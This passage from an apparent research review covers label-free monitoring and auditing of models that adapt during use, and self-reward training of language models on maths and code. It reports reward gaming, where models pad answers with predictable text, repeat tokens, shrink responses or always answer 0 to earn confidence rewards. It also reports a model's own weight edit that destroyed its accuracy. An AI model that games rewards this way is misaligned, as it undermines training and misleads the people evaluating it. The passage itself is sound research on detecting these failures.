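error rate = share flagged − right answers flagged + wrong answers missed.

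The error rate in use equals the share of predictions that the monitor flags, minus the share that are flagged but correct, plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. The monitor can measure only the first of these. It replaces the second with the rate measured on labelled source images and leaves out the third. If it flags 45% of predictions in use, and flagged but correct predictions made up 8% of the source images, the estimated error rate is at least 37%, before allowing for chance.

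The monitor is valid if, on average over time, the rate at which it flags right answers has not risen by more than the rate at which it misses wrong ones. Checking that condition requires the labels that the monitor was meant to do without. Schirmer and colleagues checked it in their experiments and found that it generally held for adapting classifiers, apart from slight violations early on.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a classifier becomes confidently wrong, fewer predictions are flagged and the lower bound falls, so the alarm may not trigger. To reduce this risk, the monitor recalculates its threshold as the classifier changes, using 1,000 labelled source images.

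The alarm went off within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods on ImageNet images with the most severe noise. It stayed silent on undamaged images, and on satellite photographs where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues also forced TENT to collapse by using a very high learning rate. The classifier soon gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. This was one fast collapse, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a slow one.

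The alarm failed for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because those methods made uncertainty a poor predictor of mistakes. Measuring how far each image lay from the nearest class's typical features worked better. A monitor may therefore need a different signal for each adaptation method.

Averaging the error since the start also delays the alarm. Suppose a classifier has a 20% error rate for 1,000 batches, and the rate then jumps to 60%. Even with perfect labels, the average would take another 143 batches to pass 25%.

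### Forecasting a failure

Another approach is to find out in advance how a system is likely to fail. He et al. propose training a language model on majority votes until it collapses, and recording how long that takes. They define the "model collapse step" as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. The original model can then go into ordinary training.

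With settings chosen to speed up the process, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. This test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers, so it could help a developer choose a model to train. But three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups.

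The collapse step is less useful as a warning during training, because a model that has reached it is already ruined. He et al.'s definition also requires the true answers, although they describe the test as label-free. The collapse step changes with the training settings, but the ranking of the models stays fairly stable.

For generative models, Zhang and colleagues, whose image generator kept producing bags but lost the most typical ones, developed a way to forecast such losses. They count a run as a failure if, after six rounds of retraining, the typical members of a rare group appear at less than half their original rate. The forecast has three steps:

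1. The researchers run some short chains of retraining and save the outputs.
2. They build training sets with different numbers of rare examples, train a separate model for one generation on each, and record what it produces.
3. They calculate the chance of moving from any number of rare examples to any other in one round, and combine these chances over six rounds.

In one test, the rare group made up 5% of the original data, and each round used 40 new real examples and 88 generated ones that had random noise added. The forecast gave a 25.6% chance of failure, and 26.4% of the full runs failed. For nine of ten kinds of model, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

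For the tenth, a diffusion model with a standard sampling method called DDIM, the forecasts were off by 16.4 points. The forecast assumes that a model in a late round responds to its training data much as an earlier one would, but this model's behaviour kept drifting. Zhang and colleagues diagnosed the drift by running more six-round chains, which the forecast is meant to avoid. All ten tests used only 128 two-dimensional points per round, far simpler than the data behind a commercial image generator.

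### Which updates do the harm?

Luo and colleagues tested whether they could tell, before keeping an update, how much it would harm a language model's predictions of real text. For each weight, they multiplied the planned change by the slope of the loss on a new passage of real text. Adding up the results gives

predicted change in loss = Σ (slope for real text × change in weight).

A positive total means that the update should make the real passage harder to predict. The rank correlation between this prediction and the measured harm ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across four settings with 96 updates each, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

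This helps explain the harm but isn't a practical way to detect it early, because it uses the same real passage that the researchers then used to measure the damage. An engineer who has such a passage can test the update on it directly, as Settlement does.

The harm was also concentrated in a few streams. Luo and colleagues gave each passage from 24 generated streams to three copies of a model that had adapted to different books. They measured how much more a copy's loss on real text rose when it learned from a passage than when it only read it.

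| Position in the stream | Average harm (nats) | Median harm (nats) | Cases above 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0 of 72 |
| Chunk 49 | 0.314 | 0.004 | 6 of 72 |
| Chunk 97 | 0.751 | 0.006 | 12 of 72 |

Average harm rose seventeenfold while the median fell almost to zero, so a monitor that tracked the median would have shown an improvement. All 12 severe late cases came from four of the 24 streams, and an auditor who picked five streams at random would have missed all four 36% of the time. But once a stream had become severely harmful to a copy, it stayed that way at every later position tested, so an auditor who checked the same stream repeatedly would have had several chances to catch it.

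### How many labelled cases does an audit need?

Labelling a random sample avoids the weaknesses of indirect signals, but small changes take many labels to detect. Suppose a system's accuracy was 80% and an auditor wants to detect a fall to 75%. The test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of cases needed is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 420.

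The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.842 sets the chance of detecting the fall, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. The calculation treats the original 80% as exact. If the auditor must estimate it from a second sample, each sample needs about 860 cases.

Labelling 420 cases at 20 a day takes three weeks. That may be soon enough to catch a slow decline, but an agent's behaviour can change abruptly after one bad lesson, as it did when the customer-service agent began offering refunds.

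The audit is much harder when only a small group is affected. The table shows how many randomly chosen cases are needed to detect the same five-point fall within one group if accuracy for everyone else stays at 80%.

| Group's share of all cases | Auditor scores the group separately | Auditor looks only at overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 420 | 420 |
| 10% | 4,200 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 42,000 | 4 million |

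If the affected group is one tenth the size, an auditor who scores it separately needs ten times as many random cases, because fewer of them come from the group. An auditor who looks only at overall accuracy needs about 100 times as many, because overall accuracy also falls by only a tenth as much. An auditor who can pick cases from the affected group needs only 420 cases, whatever the group's size.

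Even a complete failure on a small group of cases can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If accuracy on 1% of cases drops from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 15,600 random cases. An auditor who already suspected that group would need to check only two cases from it, because if its accuracy were still 80%, both answers would be wrong only 4% of the time. But an auditor who checked 100 groups this way would also flag about four whose accuracy hadn't dropped.

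## Do the findings about image classifiers hold for language models that keep learning?

An image classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot writes text of any length. To see which classifier findings also hold for chatbots, it makes sense to change one thing at a time, first the kind of data and then the kind of output.

### From images to text

In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a small multilingual language model on a task close to classification. The model answers questions by marking words in a passage, so it chooses among positions much as a classifier chooses among classes. It doesn't write text that it could later learn from.

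The researchers trained the model on ordinary English questions, then gave it streams of harder questions without the answers. These included questions with typing, translation and speech-recognition errors, and others in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Short streams contained seven tasks and long ones eleven, each in three orders. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

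| Method | Short streams | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| TENT | 32.3% | 21.3% |
| CoTTA | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| SAR, the best existing method | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| New method by Liu and colleagues | 54.0% | 57.7% |

All six existing methods did worse on average than leaving the model alone. For most of them the gap was larger on the long streams, but those streams also contained different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Task order also mattered, with TENT scoring 36.0%, 19.7% and 8.3% on the same eleven tasks in three orders. When the researchers started from a more robust model, CoTTA's shortfall was about the same on long and short streams.

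They also tested sentiment classification, or judging whether a review is positive or negative. Four existing methods stayed within two percentage points of the unadapted model on the first two collections, both in English. They then fell below it in all five languages that followed, by more than nine points in the worst case. The test used only one order, so the decline could come from accumulated errors or from the new languages being harder to adapt to.

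A common safeguard for classifiers is to skip low-confidence predictions. In the question-answering tests, this did worse than using every prediction. Liu and colleagues explain that a change in the data can make a model confident in wrong answers. A confidence filter then keeps those mistakes and discards uncertain answers that might have been useful. Their method makes several predictions with random parts of the network switched off and favours answers that come up consistently.

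### From a loss to a reward

The next step is to keep the objective and change the output. For each image, TENT lowers the entropy of the classifier's prediction, −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. A language model gives a similar set of probabilities before every token it writes. A developer can therefore average the entropy H over all T tokens in a response and reward the model for keeping it low:

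reward = −(1/T) × Σ H(pₜ),

where pₜ is the set of probabilities before token t.

A language model can be trained to lower the same quantity that TENT lowers in image classifiers, the entropy of the model's predictions, but it has another way to do so. TENT can only change the classifier's predictions, because the images are fixed. A language model also chooses the text, so training can teach it to write text in which each next token is easy to predict.

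He and colleagues compared five self-rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems, tuning the settings separately for each. In the table, yₜ is the token the model wrote, and U gives every possible token the same probability. KL is the distance measure used earlier for majority-vote training.

| Reward | Formula | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common final answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
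| Self-certainty | (1/T) × Σ KL(U, pₜ) | Gradual decline |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) × Σ H(pₜ) | Repetition |
| Trajectory entropy | (1/T) × Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) | Repetition |
| Probability | The product of all pₜ(yₜ) | Ever shorter answers |

A made-up example shows how two measures of confidence can push a model in opposite directions:

| Response | Probability reward | Trajectory-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
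| 10 tokens, each with a probability of 90% | 0.35 | −0.105 |
| 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90% | 0.00003 | −0.105 |
| 10 tokens at 90%, then 90 repeated tokens at 99.9% | 0.32 | −0.011 |

The model is equally confident about each token in both responses, but the probability reward is far lower for the second, so this reward discourages long reasoning. Length alone doesn't change the trajectory-entropy reward, but padding an answer with predictable text brings that reward much closer to its maximum of zero. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right.

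The form of failure also depends on the task and settings. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on programming problems. Self-certainty, which declined slowly on maths, did worst of the four self-rewards in their main comparison. With this reward, accuracy on 279 test problems peaked at 15.2% and fell to 9.3% by step 200, while the average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. Token entropy led to very short responses in some runs and to responses near the 8,192-token limit in others.

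Early results again showed little sign of the instability that followed. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy reached 16.6% after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% that the same model reached after 100 steps of training on real test results. That difference could be due to chance, but only the model trained on test results remained stable. The self-rewards raised confidence in right and wrong programs alike, which made confidence a worse guide to correctness.

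Some of the damage was hard to undo. When Jin and colleagues switched a model from self-certainty to real test results after 50 steps, it reached 15.1%, compared with only 12.0% when they switched after 105 steps and gave it the same amount of further training. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% after the later switch.

### Why did training on a few questions stay stable?

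In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, language models stayed stable when they trained repeatedly on a small set of questions, whereas classifiers often fail after many passes through the same images. The stable model trained on 32 questions, 600 times each, while the model that collapsed trained on 512 questions, only about 38 times each. Both results held in all three repeats.

This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10-C tests by Hoang and colleagues, in which each pass contained 150,000 images rather than a few dozen.

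Training stayed stable even on the 32 questions chosen because the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, and scores on separate competition problems still rose.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few questions through local changes to its weights, while a large set forces a broader change in behaviour. The model's responses moved less with 32 questions, which fits this explanation. But they measured this movement only on the training questions, and the higher competition scores show that behaviour elsewhere did change.

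Another possible explanation is that a small training set soon runs out of questions with split votes. A question stops producing updates once its vote is unanimous, but a larger set keeps supplying questions that are still split. This would also be consistent with Ding's theory, in which each question can settle on its own answer before a shared tendency takes over.

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong votes largely cancel across questions, but they predict trouble when a model revisits the same questions until the errors add up. The stable runs on 32 questions seem to conflict with this prediction, unless the updates had nearly stopped before enough error accumulated.

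Three further experiments could help separate these explanations:

1. Researchers could measure how far the model's responses move on questions outside the training set. A local change should leave most of them nearly untouched.
2. They could compare small and large sets after the same number of updates from split votes, rather than the same number of training steps. If the difference disappeared, the lack of disagreement would be the likely cause.
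3. They could train a model on the 32 wrongly answered questions but reward any answer in the correct format. If competition scores rose as much, the model had probably learned to present its answers properly rather than to solve harder problems.

Better formatting is unlikely to explain every gain from a small set. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. After training, its single responses to those problems were right 68.1% of the time, while the most common of 1,024 answers from the original model was right 50.8% of the time. The model therefore did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers, although the gain of 17 points amounts to only about five problems.

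However, a small set isn't always safe. Jin and colleagues trained their model on the 279 programming problems in the test, without using the correct results. Accuracy declined more slowly than with the larger training set, but it still fell from 16% to 10% when the reward was self-certainty. The size of this set falls between those that were stable and unstable in the maths tests, and the rewards also differed.

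### Do the same remedies work?

The evidence on averaged teachers is mixed. In the question-answering tests, a basic teacher with a fixed moving average scored 40.7%, below the unadapted model's 54.2%. This result matches those from the long image tests.

Researchers have also tried moving averages in majority-vote training. In *M-GRPO* (2025), a slowly changing copy of the model helps produce the answers used for voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that labels from a moving-average teacher kept getting more accurate during training. A frozen teacher's labels barely improved, and those from ordinary voting improved briefly before their accuracy fell almost to zero.

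This is evidence that frozen teachers are not always better. But the moving-average teacher for image classifiers also did well at first, so only longer runs can show whether a moving average prevents failure in language models or just delays it. In experiments by He and colleagues, a weak penalty for moving away from the original model delayed a collapse by only about 40 steps.

Partial resets helped much more in question answering. After each update, the method by Liu and colleagues restores a random share of the teacher's weights to their original values. Without these resets, the method's average score fell from 55.9% to 47.6%. Replacing its adjustable moving average with a fixed one lowered the score by only half a point. The resets were clearly worthwhile here, but the comparison doesn't show how much useful learning they erased. The tests on long text streams measured that loss more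 directly.

| Finding in image classifiers | Evidence in language models | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gains can mislead | Direct support | Accuracy rose and then fell on maths and code |
| Long streams reveal failures that short ones miss | Direct support, with exceptions | Damage grew in the long text streams, but 600 updates on 32 or 128 questions were stable |
| Moving averages only delay failure | Indirect support and some counter-evidence | A basic averaged teacher did worse than no adaptation in question answering, but the teacher in *Co-rewarding* kept improving |
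| Resets cost useful learning | Direct support | Frequent resets in text streams prevented most of the harm but kept only 44% of the benefit on real text |

### Would larger models or checkable answers make a difference?

Language models work on more varied tasks than these classifiers. A classifier chooses from the same few classes for every image, so a bias towards one class affects the whole stream of images. Wrong answers to unrelated maths questions are less likely to push a language model's weights in the same direction. But a language model can still learn a habit that earns a reward on almost every task, such as padding its text or always answering 0.

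A language model can also make the problem worse by learning from its own writing, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change the next image it sees. In the long text streams, keeping updates from text the model had just written did far more harm than learning from text written by a frozen copy.

In some language tasks, a program can check the model's answers, a protection that the image tests lacked. Even when the model checks its own answers, checking can be easier than solving. He et al. tested this with number puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model wrote an expression, judged whether it was correct and trained on that judgement. Its judgements became less reliable around step 200 but then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising.

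This worked less reliably with a weaker checker. A model already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both sets of checking instructions, while the basic version succeeded with only one. The result also may not extend to tasks where checking is nearly as hard as writing, because a model judges a simple sum more reliably than an essay.

Larger models are not consistently more stable. In the majority-vote tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the version with 4 billion weights, and a model with 3 billion weights stayed stable longer than a related one with 8 billion. Earlier training made a large difference. Of two models with 1.5 billion weights, one had almost no correct rewards by step 200, while the other, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, had more than 80% correct throughout. Self-rewards still made this second model worse in Jin and colleagues' main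 programming tests.

A larger model did help in a different kind of self-updating. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let Qwen3.5 models inspect and edit their own weights using graded answers to practice problems. The smallest model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they failed its tests, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In its best session, the largest model, with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

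The largest model also withdrew its edits in five of its first eight sessions after a test on separate practice problems. These results suggest that a more capable model can make better use of outside evidence. They don't show that it could safely keep learning from its own judgments, because every session used graded answers and restarted from the original weights.
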